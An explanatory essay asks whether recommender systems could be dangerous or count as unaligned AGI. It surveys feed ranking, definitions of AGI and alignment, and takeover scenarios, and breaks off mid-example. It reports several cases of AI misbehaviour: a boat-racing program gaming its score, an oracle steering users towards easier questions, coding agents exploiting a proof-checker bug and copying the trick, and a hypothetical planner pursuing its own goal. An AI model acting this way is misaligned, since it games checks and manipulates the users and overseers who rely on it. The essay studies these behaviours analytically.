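# Could a Highly Capable Recommendation System Be Dangerous, and What Counts as an Unaligned AGI?

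## Recommenders, optimisers, tools and agents

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks a few items for a user from a very large set. Vendrov and Nixon, in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, give the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix as central cases. They treat search engines and shopping sites as less central, because people usually come to those with a request. Most engineers would classify recommenders as narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, however well they do it. Fears about AI and human survival usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and in particular unaligned AGI, which pursues or optimises for something other than what the relevant people intend or value. Definitions of AGI and unaligned AGI differ on the details.

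The possible dangers of recommendation systems are worth examining because of the scale on which these systems work. A program that ranks videos moves no money and gives no orders, and anyone can close the app, but such programs reach a very large audience. Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026) counts 5.81 billion social media users. Güneş's *Dünya ortalamasını 7 saat aştık! Haftada 26 saat sosyal medyadayız* (2026) cites the same report's world average for time spent on social media and short video, which is 19 hours and 18 minutes a week, or about two and three-quarter hours a day. Meta's apps alone averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), though that figure includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people mainly use to write to each other.

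Small changes to the ordering move a lot of this time. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that one quarter's ranking changes had raised time spent on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, by over 4% (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*). Vendrov and Nixon call the effort behind such gains one of the most powerful optimisation processes in the world, and they think the metrics it raises, such as clicks and time spent, are only weakly related to what users care about. They also blamed recommenders for addiction and political radicalisation, but in 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". The puzzle is that each of the software's actions is trivial, yet together they amount to a very large optimisation of human behaviour.

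### How a recommender works

Most large recommenders share a design, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes. Some of its co-authors build such systems professionally. The feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because its code and documentation are public. X put the code online in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and the documentation, revised in May (X, 2026), covers every stage from opening the app to seeing a post.

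When someone opens the app, the software loads their recent history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows, and the rest come from the whole social network. To find the second group, one part of a neural network turns the person's history into a list of numbers, another part turns each post into a similar list, and the software fetches the posts whose numbers best match the person's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked.

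This first cut removes almost all of the items, because the model that does the careful scoring is far too slow to run on billions of them while a user waits. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017), by the company's engineers, describes narrowing billions of images to roughly 1,000. *TwERC* (2023) describes a first cut of Twitter's advertisements that leaves a few thousand.

That second model predicts how the user will respond to each surviving post. X's version estimates the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post and following its author, but also muting, blocking and reporting. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on feeds and personal authenticity, likens this to the work of an actuary, who judges one person's risk from the record of similar people. The recommender predicts a user's response from how similar users responded to similar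 posts.

A formula then boils the predictions down to one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions the company wants have positive weights, and blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. The choice of weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A pleasant holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.29. A provocative opinion has chances of 5%, 4% and 0.1%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35. The opinion ranks higher, although people are four times as likely to like the photo and ten times as likely to report the opinion. If a reply counted 5, the photo would win by 0.24 to 0.15. Real weights can be just as lopsided. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source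 Algorithm?* records that in the code Twitter released in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet, and a reply was worth many times more than either.

Many systems adjust the list as a whole before showing it. X ranks additional posts by the same author lower so that one account cannot fill the feed.

The person then scrolls, and the software logs what they do. Engineers train the next version of the model on those logs, and the cycle starts again. Because the logs hold responses only to items the system showed, its earlier selections shape what it learns next. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes a component that memorised which pairings had drawn engagement before. It significantly boosted engagement but also introduced feedback loops. *TwERC* describes a component built specifically to combat such loops.

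People intervene in this cycle at several points. Teams choose the weights, try changes on small groups of users in A/B tests, and keep a change if the metrics they care about improve. Those metrics usually start from *engagement*, which Stray and colleagues define as user behaviour that occurs in the normal course of using a platform and that someone thinks correlates with value to the user, the platform or others. The correlation can fail for mundane reasons. For example, if older people read more slowly, time spent on an article will overstate how much they enjoyed it. Facebook and YouTube therefore also ask small samples of users whether posts were worth their time or recommendations satisfied them, and companies commonly train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

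### What makes an output good

The word "optimises" doesn't specify how a recommender or its makers score an output. The three main ways of scoring have very different consequences for the people who receive the recommendations.

The oldest is fit to past data. In the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people rated films, the winning measure was the root-mean-square error, as Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, recall in their short history of the field. For N ratings, it is

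√( (1/N) Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² )

If a viewer gave a film four stars and the program predicted three, the error is one star. The prediction cannot change the rating, because the viewer has already given it, so the program can reduce its error only by describing people more accurately.

An output can also be scored by the user's immediate response, which means it reaches a person before it is scored. As phones replaced ratings with a stream of clicks, scrolls and viewing times, companies began to reward whatever drew an immediate reaction. A system that optimises only this immediate score and ignores later ones is *myopic*.

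The score can instead depend on a long-run outcome, such as total viewing over a month or whether a subscriber is still paying next year. Companies have good reason to want this, since a subscription business depends on retention, but it is hard to do. Stray and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing designs struggled with long-term outcomes, and listed this as an open problem. There has been some progress since. Part of the gain that Li reported for Reels came from replacing a model that judged each clip by itself with one that ranks whole sequences of clips, which extends the horizon from one clip to several.

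Real systems mix these methods. A ranker like X's learns to predict engagement from past records, and the feed then uses those predictions to choose posts that users are likely to respond to.

To see why the horizon matters, suppose a recommender must choose between two clips for one viewer, and its only objective is minutes watched. Clip A leads to 20 minutes of viewing a day for 30 days. Clip B leads to 15 minutes today and, by forming a habit, 25 minutes on each of the next 29 days.

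| Total minutes after | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 15 |
| 2 days | 40 | 40 |
| 3 days | 60 | 65 |
| 30 days | 600 | 740 |

A myopic system compares 20 minutes with 15 and picks A, while a system that adds up the month's minutes compares 600 with 740 and picks B. Nobody instructed either system to form habits, and the code need not mention them. The second system picks the habit-forming option because it yields more minutes. The horizon doesn't have to be long, since B's total is already higher by the third day. If the system discounts the future, so that a minute on one day counts for a fixed fraction of a minute the day before, it still picks B whenever that fraction is above one half.

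The example assumes that the long-horizon system can learn that B leads to more viewing later, perhaps from records that follow viewers for weeks. The total would be 740 whether clip B was the first lesson of a piano course or the first spin of an online slot machine, so it doesn't show whether the viewer is worse off. A company could also end up showing B without a long-horizon system. If it runs two myopic versions side by side for a month and keeps the one with more total minutes, it will keep the version that happens to show B. How far real training rewards this sort of influence, and how much real recommendations change people, are empirical questions.

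### Optimisers, agents, tools and oracles

An *optimiser* is a process that searches among options for one that scores high on some measure. For example, a courier firm's route software tries thousands of sequences for the day's stops and keeps the shortest route.

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them, usually over many steps. Someone moving house acts as an agent when they give notice in March and book a van for May because of where they expect to be living in June. Software can be an agent too. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a program to find the cheapest nonstop flight to Tokyo and book a refundable hotel, leaving the comparing and booking to the program.

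*Tool AI* gives people information or options and leaves them to act, as a satnav does when it suggests routes to a driver. An *oracle* is a tool AI that only answers questions. A phone app that identifies a mushroom's species from a photograph is a simple oracle.

The labels can overlap. A satnav is both a tool and an optimiser, and a recommender is usually described as both too, because it searches for high-scoring items and a person decides what to do with them. Abdollahpouri and colleagues likewise describe the recommender as ranking and the human as executing. This description doesn't fit every recommender. A feed that starts the next video by itself does more than offer an option, and some recommendations now go to a software shopping or travel agent, so no person reviews the list before the purchase. The long-horizon system in the two-clip example also fits much of the definition of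 an agent, since it chooses today's clip based on what it predicts the viewer will do next week. The myopic system does not fit that part of the definition, even though it runs on the same servers with the same clips.

Capability, generality and agency are separate properties. *Capability* is how well a system does what it does, *generality* is how many kinds of task it can do, and *agency* is how far it chooses actions for their expected outcomes. A chess program beats every human but can only play chess. A chatbot that only answers questions may be very general but have little agency. A robot vacuum cleaner acts in the world for an hour at a time but is neither clever nor versatile. Systems with similar architectures can also differ in generality. X's engineers adapted the architecture of their ranker from Grok-1, a general-purpose language model, for the much narrower job of predicting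 engagement.

"A highly capable recommender" could mean a system that predicts clicks almost perfectly and has no other use, or one that has acquired a working knowledge of psychology, language and politics because such knowledge helps to predict clicks. Much of the dispute is about whether a system could predict clicks that well without it.

### What could go wrong, and four positions

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would be one, and so would a worldwide tyranny that never ended. A *takeover* is an AI system gaining control that people cannot take back. It is one route to existential catastrophe, but not the only one. An *existential risk factor* makes an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one by itself. For example, if half the population stopped believing any public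 health advice, a later pandemic could be far worse.

There are four competing positions on whether a recommender could bring about any of these. The first is that a recommender capable enough at predicting and steering people would have to understand so much of the world that it would be an AGI, whatever its makers called it. The second is that a takeover needs an agent, so a system that only ranks items will not seize control, however well it ranks them. The third is that strong optimisation for the wrong measure is dangerous even without an agent. The fourth is that catastrophe does not need a takeover, because recommenders could do lasting damage to how societies think and decide while people remain nominally in charge.

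## What counts as an unaligned AGI

The four positions use the same words in different ways. Someone who argues that a very capable recommender would be an AGI has to define AGI, and someone who argues that only an agent could seize control has to say which systems are agents. "Unaligned" and "AGI" are both disputed terms, and a system can meet the definition of one without meeting the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

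### AGI as a kind of agent

Some definitions of AGI require agency. The AI researcher Richard Ngo defines an AGI as an "artificial agent" that applies domain-general skills, such as reasoning, memory and planning, and performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. His examples of these tasks are running a company, writing a program and coming up with a new scientific theory. He concedes that the definition is imprecise, but says that seventeenth-century physicists got by with a vague notion of energy.

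Agency matters to Ngo because he is writing about the goals a system may acquire in training. He distinguishes systems that pursue goals from those that follow heuristics, which go straight from a situation to an action, much as a driver brakes at a red light without picturing a crash. A system that pursues goals represents the outcomes its actions might have and picks an action by how highly it values those outcomes. Taken literally, this distinction means that X's ranker already pursues goals, since it predicts fifteen possible responses to each post and weighs them. But it predicts only the user's next response, and it can only rank posts, so it lacks the general skills that Ngo's definition also requires.

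OpenAI's charter contains a similar condition, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes this definition in a review of nine. An oracle that gave better advice than any consultant would have trouble qualifying, because someone else would have to carry out the advice. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a related standard called artificial capable intelligence. In his test, an AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on complex real-world tasks, but they warn that targeting only profit could create alignment risks.

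### AGI as a level of ability

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave agency out of their definition of AGI. They argue that a definition should describe what a system can do rather than how it does it, so an AGI need not think like a person or be conscious. They also count a system's potential, so it could be an AGI without being deployed.

"Levels of AGI" classifies systems in a grid by performance and generality. Performance is measured against adults who have the relevant skill. A general system is one that can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

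| Performance | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
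| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 |

Most older ideas of AGI correspond to the "competent" level in the general column. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence, outperforms the world's best scientists but is still narrow. A recommender that could influence people better than any advertiser or campaign manager would be in the same cell as AlphaFold. Getting even better at influence would not make it general, because it would have to master other tasks too.

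The grid allows for a recommender that is more general than it looks. Morris and colleagues separate a system's ability from the interface people use. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "expert" in theory, although awkward prompts kept most people's results at the "competent" level. By the same reasoning, a ranking network with broad abilities would count as general even if its only output were a list of videos and viewers had no way to tell. Those who think a capable enough video recommender might reach AGI have something like this in mind.

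Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, with six levels from no AI at all to a fully autonomous agent. One of their examples is getting most of one's entertainment from a sophisticated recommender. They class this as using AI as a "consultant", which plays a substantial part but only when a person calls on it, and they list over-trust, radicalisation and targeted manipulation as risks. They list misalignment only for fully autonomous agents. These are examples, so they don't show that a recommender can't be misaligned, but they fit the paper's general view of risk. On that view, the danger from narrow systems at every performance level probably comes more from what people do with them, and existential concerns mostly arise with general systems at the top two performance levels.

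*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test. To count as an AGI, a system has to think at least as well as a well-educated adult, across as wide a range of areas. The paper uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide this into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and storing new long-term memories. Each ability is worth 10%, and an AGI scores 100%. On this test, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

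The test includes planning but doesn't require agency. The planning items ask for a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal, so a system can pass them by writing a good plan without carrying it out. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, is one of five parts of the reasoning score. A recommender that had perfect theory of mind but no other abilities would therefore score below 10%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper from Google, similarly proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match.

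Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use a looser standard. For them an AGI performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with "competent AGI" in the DeepMind grid. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system far above people in virtually every field.) Behind this informal description they place a mathematical one, the Legg–Hutter score:

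score = Σ (2^−K × expected reward in the task)

The sum runs over every task that a computer could simulate, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task whose description is one bit shorter counts twice as much. Nobody can calculate the total, and Genewein and colleagues only use it to make sense of intelligence as a continuous scale. Excelling at one task adds to only one term of an infinite sum, so extreme skill at recommending videos adds very little. The sum measures the intelligence of an agent, which here means anything that takes in observations and returns outputs, whether a chatbot or a robot.

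Whether existing chatbots count as AGIs depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked the claim that they are AGIs because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It used evidence from 2024 and 2025 and five families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The DeepMind grid, the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions gave no answer without data on how much human labour the systems replace. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another judge might mark some cases differently. But more evidence about what the systems can do would not make the families agree, because they measure different things.

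### Whether an AGI must be an agent

Genewein and colleagues argue that, at least in theory, high cognitive ability can be separated from the pursuit of long-term goals. They mention oracles, which might answer questions at a superhuman level without having goals of their own, and "Scientist AI", a proposal for systems that explain what they observe and take no direct action to influence the world. They also mention myopic systems, which might have fewer reasons than a long-range planner to gather resources or resist being switched off. In practice, however, they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be autonomous agents, because checking every step with a person is slow and expensive.

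But they add that an oracle is itself an agent if it keeps answering questions in a world that persists from one question to the next, though its only actions are its answers. Even if its only goal is to keep its future prediction errors low, it can do that either by predicting better or by making the future easier to predict, for example by manipulating its users into asking easier questions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an oracle is wrong about the weather 10% of the time and about share prices 40% of the time. If half the questions are about each subject, its overall error rate is 25%. Now suppose it makes its answers about shares so tedious that people ask about them less, until 80% of questions are about the weather. Its error rate falls to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, although its forecasts are no more accurate on either subject.

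A feed is in much the same position. It only chooses what someone sees next, but the same person comes back tomorrow, and what they saw today may affect what they click on then. By Genewein and colleagues' reasoning, calling a system a "tool" does not settle whether it has an incentive to influence people. Whether a system learns to act on that incentive depends on how its makers train it.

Requiring an AGI to be an agent excludes hardly anything if "agent" covers anything whose outputs affect its later inputs, since almost every recommender in use would then qualify. In a stricter sense, an agent must form plans and pursue them over many steps. An AGI that isn't an agent in this sense is at least conceivable, and Ngo's definition rules it out by stipulation. The rest of the discussion uses the stricter sense because people who worry about a takeover usually have it in mind.

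### Intentions, goals and power

The most influential definition of alignment, now known as intent alignment, comes from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), which calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The analogy is to a human assistant who does their best for an employer. An assistant who buys coffee because they mistakenly believe the employer likes it is still aligned. Learning more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

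This works well for a chatbot but is harder to apply to a feed. A ranking model has no concept of its operator, and it isn't obvious that it "tries" to do anything for anyone. Christiano allows that alignment may lose its meaning for very limited systems, such as one that can't recognise or communicate with its operator.

Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, avoids the problem by using a much less demanding definition. He counts a system as misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its designers intended, and he says it has a goal whenever describing it as having that goal helps people to predict, understand or control what it does. For example, we can say that a chess program wants to capture the queen because that helps the opponent to guess its next move. By this standard, a feed that keeps finding ways to hold people's attention,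 whatever they like, has the goal of holding their attention.

Dung's main example is a program that OpenAI trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to win races, but they trained it on the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The program found a spot where it could drive in circles and hit targets repeatedly, crashing into a wall and another boat as it went. It never finished the race, but it got a higher score than it could have by racing normally.

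Dung compares the boat program with ChatGPT, which told people falsehoods that its makers did not want it to tell. The boat program learned from rewards in a simulated world, while ChatGPT learned from predicting text and from human ratings. GPT-3, an earlier model with similar faults, learned from text prediction alone. Dung concludes that misalignment does not depend on any particular architecture or training method. It also comes in degrees, and machine learning normally produces some of it unless designers work hard to remove it. A system does not have to be an agent in the strict sense to be misaligned, so a recommender can be misaligned as easily as a robot.

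He insists on separating misalignment from incompetence. A chess program that loses every game may have the right goal but lack the skill to achieve it. One sign of misalignment is that the intended behaviour would have been easier than what the system did, as with the boat. Another is that the problem gets worse as the system becomes more capable. A recommender can fail in either way. If a company trains one to predict which videos people will later say were worth their time, and it predicts badly because few people answer surveys, it is incompetent. If it predicts those answers well but the company's formula still ranks videos by expected minutes, the poor choices come from misalignment.

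Simon Friederich, a philosopher, is one of the few writers to define unaligned AGI explicitly, and he does so to recommend it. Following Christiano, he calls AGI systems aligned if they always try to do what their operators want, and unaligned if they don't. He deliberately defines "AGI" loosely, so that it could be one agent or many specialised systems that are only generally intelligent together, as long as it plays a major part in who holds power.

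"Unaligned" is not a criticism under this definition. Friederich keeps the phrase "catastrophically misaligned" for systems whose goals clash so badly with human welfare that the systems subjugate or kill people. He thinks liberal democracies may do best with AGI that is unaligned in a good way, meaning it helps people and respects their rights but refuses to become the instrument of whoever is in charge. He compares it with a university that protects its academic freedom, or a constitutional court. Many people would call such a system aligned with humanity. Friederich accepts that the word can be used that way, but he avoids doing so because "alignment" normally suggests that one party controls and another obeys.

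### Whose intentions count

Christiano wrote about an operator in 2018, but in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP he said that an aligned AI tries to do "what we want it to do". He described the typical bad case as a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The distinction between the operator and humanity usually doesn't matter, because the rogue AI in such stories is bad for both.

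Whether a recommendation feed is aligned depends on whose wishes count, and examining the software would not settle that. The company that sets the weights in the ranking formula has the best claim to be the operator, and the person scrolling is closer to being the material that the system works on. If the company wants more minutes of viewing and the feed delivers them, the feed does exactly what its owner wants. It may still serve its users badly, for example by keeping someone up until two in the morning who had meant to go to bed at eleven.

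In a footnote, Dung suggests that social media recommenders may be misaligned, assuming that their designers meant to show people things they would like and used clicks or watch time as an easily measured substitute. But he admits that the designers' intentions may have been worse than that, in which case it is doubtful whether this is misalignment. Suppose two companies run identical code, but the founders of the first wanted people to enjoy their evenings and chose watch time as a rough measure of enjoyment, while the founders of the second just wanted watch time. By Dung's definition, only the first company's feed is misaligned, although both feeds affect viewers in the same way.

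This objection to Dung is weaker than it may seem, because he separates the technical problem of making a system do what its designers want from the ethical problem of which values, or whose, it ought to serve. He also allows that society may want to constrain what designers can ask for. The watch-time feed could do what its designers want and still serve the wrong values. The distinction also affects how likely anyone is to fix the fault. Dung observes that misaligned systems tend to be less useful, as when a chatbot makes up facts, so their makers have a reason to improve them. But a feed that holds people's attention against their better judgement is still useful to the company that owns it, which is under pressure to change it only if users leave, advertisers complain or a regulator steps in.

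Making users the judges doesn't remove the difficulty, because people want different things at different times. Someone can tap on one more clip at night and regret it in the morning. Recommendations might also change what people want. Dung's footnote mentions the hypothesis that a recommender could shape users' preferences until they became easier to predict and satisfy. If a system counts as aligned whenever users are content with what they get, it could qualify by changing what they want. To exclude this, a definition would have to use the preferences people had beforehand or those they would have after careful thought, and both are difficult to measure.

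*Bounded Alignment* (2025) goes further and argues that "alignment" is the wrong word, because it implies that there is something to align with, and nobody can rigorously define a single set of human values. The paper proposes that an AGI should instead acquire a personal code of ethics and apply it to everything it does. That may be good advice for building a general agent, but it doesn't help with a ranking model, which can't have a code of ethics. For recommenders, it seems best to specify each time whose wishes are at issue, as in "unaligned with its users" or "unaligned with its owner", because a system can be one without being the other.

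### Five systems put to the test

The definitions are easier to understand when applied to particular systems. Three of the five systems below are imaginary, so their properties have to be specified in advance.

The *video feed* is an ordinary feed trained to produce watch time, which is what its owner wants. The *persuader* is a recommender with the same objective that is superhuman at persuading people but ignorant of everything else. The *planner* is the persuader with a model of the world broad enough for human-level work in most fields and its own goal of maximising viewing over the coming decades, whether or not its owner still wants that. The *oracle* answers any question better than any human expert and does nothing else. The *coding agent* is one of those in use in 2026. Genewein and colleagues report that these agents can translate a program of half a million lines into another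 programming language in under two weeks.

| System | AGI if it must be an agent (Ngo)? | AGI by ability alone (Morris and colleagues)? | Unaligned with its owner? | Unaligned with its users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video feed | No | No | No | To some degree |
| Persuader | No | No | No | Probably |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle | No | Yes | Only if it steers its users | Only if it steers its users |
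| Coding agent | Disputed | Disputed | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The video feed is not an AGI under any definition quoted here. Whether it is aligned depends on whether we judge it by its owner's wishes or its users'. The entry is "to some degree" because people enjoy much of what a feed shows them and, as Dung points out, misalignment isn't all or nothing.

The persuader isn't an AGI either, however good it gets. Dung describes an AGI as a system that is better than people in some strategically important domains and has notable competence in many others. The persuader meets the first condition, since Dung counts persuasion among the important domains, but it doesn't meet the second.

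Agency matters most in the case of the oracle. Its abilities alone put it far beyond the threshold for AGI, but Ngo's definition excludes it because it forms no plans of its own. It would qualify under the broad sense of "agent" that Genewein and colleagues use in their remark about oracles. The description doesn't establish whether the oracle is aligned. It is aligned with the people who ask if it only tries to answer truthfully, but not if it nudges them towards easier questions.

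The coding agent is clearly an agent, so the argument is about how general it is. Someone using Ngo's examples would note that it writes software better than most people and that similar models now help with scientific research. Genewein and colleagues hold that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGIs. A system that remembers nothing from one week to the next could score at most 90% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it would fall short of AGI however well it programmed.

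These systems mostly do what people ask, but Genewein and colleagues describe groups of agents that regularly began to coordinate and look for other ways to satisfy an automated evaluator when ordinary methods failed. In one case study, agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. It would be odd to call that group either aligned or unaligned.

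Only the planner counts as an unaligned AGI whichever definitions are used. An oracle that steers its users also counts if ability alone is enough for AGI, and the coding agent may count if the standard for generality is low. The feed and the persuader don't count under any of the definitions.

### Unaligned AGI and dangerous AI

The persuader could do enormous harm without being an AGI or being unaligned with its operator. A government that owned one could use it to stay in power, and the persuader would be doing exactly what the government wanted.

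Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of strategically important AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including an AI that can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, one that can run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks, and one that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. An AI that can design a pathogen might know nothing of history, music or law. Conversely, a system could score 100% on their test and have no access to a laboratory or a network. Joseph Carlsmith's three conditions for AI that might seize power (advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness) are also based on what makes a system dangerous, and a system can meet them without matching human abilities in every area.

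The boat that drove in circles was thoroughly misaligned but harmed nobody, so a misaligned system isn't always dangerous. Friederich argues that an AGI could also be dangerous without being misaligned. An AGI that always obeyed its operators would give them more power than any existing weapon or surveillance system, and he thinks somebody would almost certainly abuse it sooner or later, perhaps to set up a dictatorship that nobody could remove. The danger from catastrophically misaligned AGI might be very high at first, he says, but it would largely disappear once people learned to build AGI that obeyed them. The danger from obedient AGI would last as long as the AGI did. If he is right, solving the alignment problem in Christiano's sense would replace one existential danger with another. His scenarios don't depend on any mistake in the software, but he admits that they are speculative,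 and they assume that existing checks on power would fail against an operator with AGI.

Learning that a recommender isn't an unaligned AGI tells us little about how dangerous it is. It makes one danger less likely, that of a system with broad abilities working against the people who built it. The persuader example also assumes that a system could become superhuman at persuading people while remaining ignorant of everything else, which some people reject.

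## The case that a capable recommender would become an AGI

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who makes science videos for YouTube, thinks YouTube's recommender could become an AGI. In 2021 he thought this was quite likely to happen within about ten years. He co-founded Tournesol, a non-profit website where volunteers compare YouTube videos on criteria such as scientific accuracy and entertainment value. *Tournesol* (2021), a paper on the platform, describes the goal as a large, secure database of reliable human judgements that would help researchers build better recommenders. If Hoang is right about YouTube, the volunteers are helping to align a future AGI.

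### Hoang's argument

Hoang, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as len.hoang.lnh, starts from the orthogonality thesis. This idea, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The goal is trivial, but the machine could still learn chemistry, finance and human psychology, because they would all help it make more paperclips. Hoang applies the same reasoning to a machine whose only goal is watch time. He says that people shouldn't judge what an algorithm can do by the simplicity of its task, and that anyone who worries about AGI should worry about the most sophisticated maximising algorithms in existence.

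He thought those algorithms were recommenders. He claimed that companies had put far more money and computing power into them than OpenAI had put into GPT-3, and that the profits gave them good reason to continue. Vendrov and Nixon had a similar impression of the investment, which they described as thousands of engineers and "a significant fraction of global computing power".

Knowing more about the world would also make a recommender better at its job. Suppose a woman watches three videos about repairing a boiler in November. A system that only tracks which videos the same people watch will recommend a fourth. A system that understood boilers, weather and household budgets might work out that by now she has either fixed the boiler or called a plumber, and recommend something on cutting heating bills. It would have plenty to learn from, because people upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube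 every minute, on nearly everything people do. Many of those videos are about YouTube, so a system that learned from all of them could also learn about itself.

Hoang doesn't think a recommender would need a body to become an AGI. He finds the word "intelligence" unhelpful and prefers to look at how well an algorithm models the world and how well it plans for the long term, and he doesn't think being able to move around matters much to either. He also argues that YouTube's algorithm is already "quite general", because it handles sound, images and text, and it captions and translates as well as recommending.

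This last point was weaker in 2021 than it sounds, because a company can own a captioning program, a translation program and a ranking program without any of them learning from the others. Engineers have since begun to connect these abilities. The Chinese video company Kuaishou now feeds its recommender each clip's caption, tags, speech transcript, on-screen text, cover image and five sample frames, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025).

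Hoang also warns against assuming that recommenders are simple. Nobody can watch more than a tiny fraction of what YouTube's algorithm processes, so nobody can know what it has learned. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. That is a good reason for caution, but not knowing what a system has learned isn't evidence that it has learned a great deal.

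When readers doubted that a recommender could be an AGI, Hoang asked whether they rejected the orthogonality thesis. They could accept it and still have this doubt. The thesis implies that an AGI could have watch time as its only goal, as the planner in the previous section does, but not that training a system to increase watch time will produce an AGI. Hoang therefore needs his other claim, that predicting people well enough requires a broad understanding of their world.

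In a small online poll that Hoang held in 2021, twelve people estimated the chance that a recommender like YouTube's could become an AGI. Seven put it at 15% or less, and the other five, including Hoang, put it at 95% or more. But all fifteen people who answered a further question gave at least a 66% chance that YouTube's recommender would be an existential threat if it did become an AGI. The respondents were readers of a website about AI risk, so the poll isn't evidence of wider opinion, but it does show that people who share most of Hoang's assumptions can still disagree with him about whether a recommender could become an AGI.

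### The Predict-O-Matic

YouTube's recommender might seem harmless even if it became an AGI, because world leaders don't consult it and it can only suggest videos. People who debated Hoang's claim online in 2021 answered this objection by comparing the recommender to the Predict-O-Matic, a machine in a short story that Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, published in October 2019.

In the Predict-O-Matic story, a machine answers questions about the future, and its makers want it only to be accurate. The characters argue about whether it is safe. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists four dangers from the story. First, the machine's answers shape events, because if it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them. Second, it may favour a dull or oppressive world because such a world is easier to predict. Third, if it works like a betting market,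 someone can bet on an unlikely event and then make it happen. Fourth, part of the machine may begin to think strategically. That part gives useful predictions most of the time, so training preserves it, but it occasionally distorts an answer for its own purposes.

The first of these dangers is the self-fulfilling prophecy, which *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines as a prophecy that becomes more likely because someone makes it. Credit scores may work this way. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argue that labelling someone a bad risk makes their next loan more expensive, and so makes them more likely to go broke. A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true. In 2014 a widely reported projection put Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened. The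 projection helped prompt the international response that kept the number far lower.

A simple feed could drift into a self-fulfilling prophecy too. Imagine that one forecasts what percentage of its viewers will want videos about a new diet, and promotes the videos more heavily when the forecast is higher. With no promotion, 10% of viewers would be interested. Each extra point in the forecast adds 0.8 of a point to real interest, because some people who see the videos become curious:

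actual interest = 10 + 0.8 × forecast

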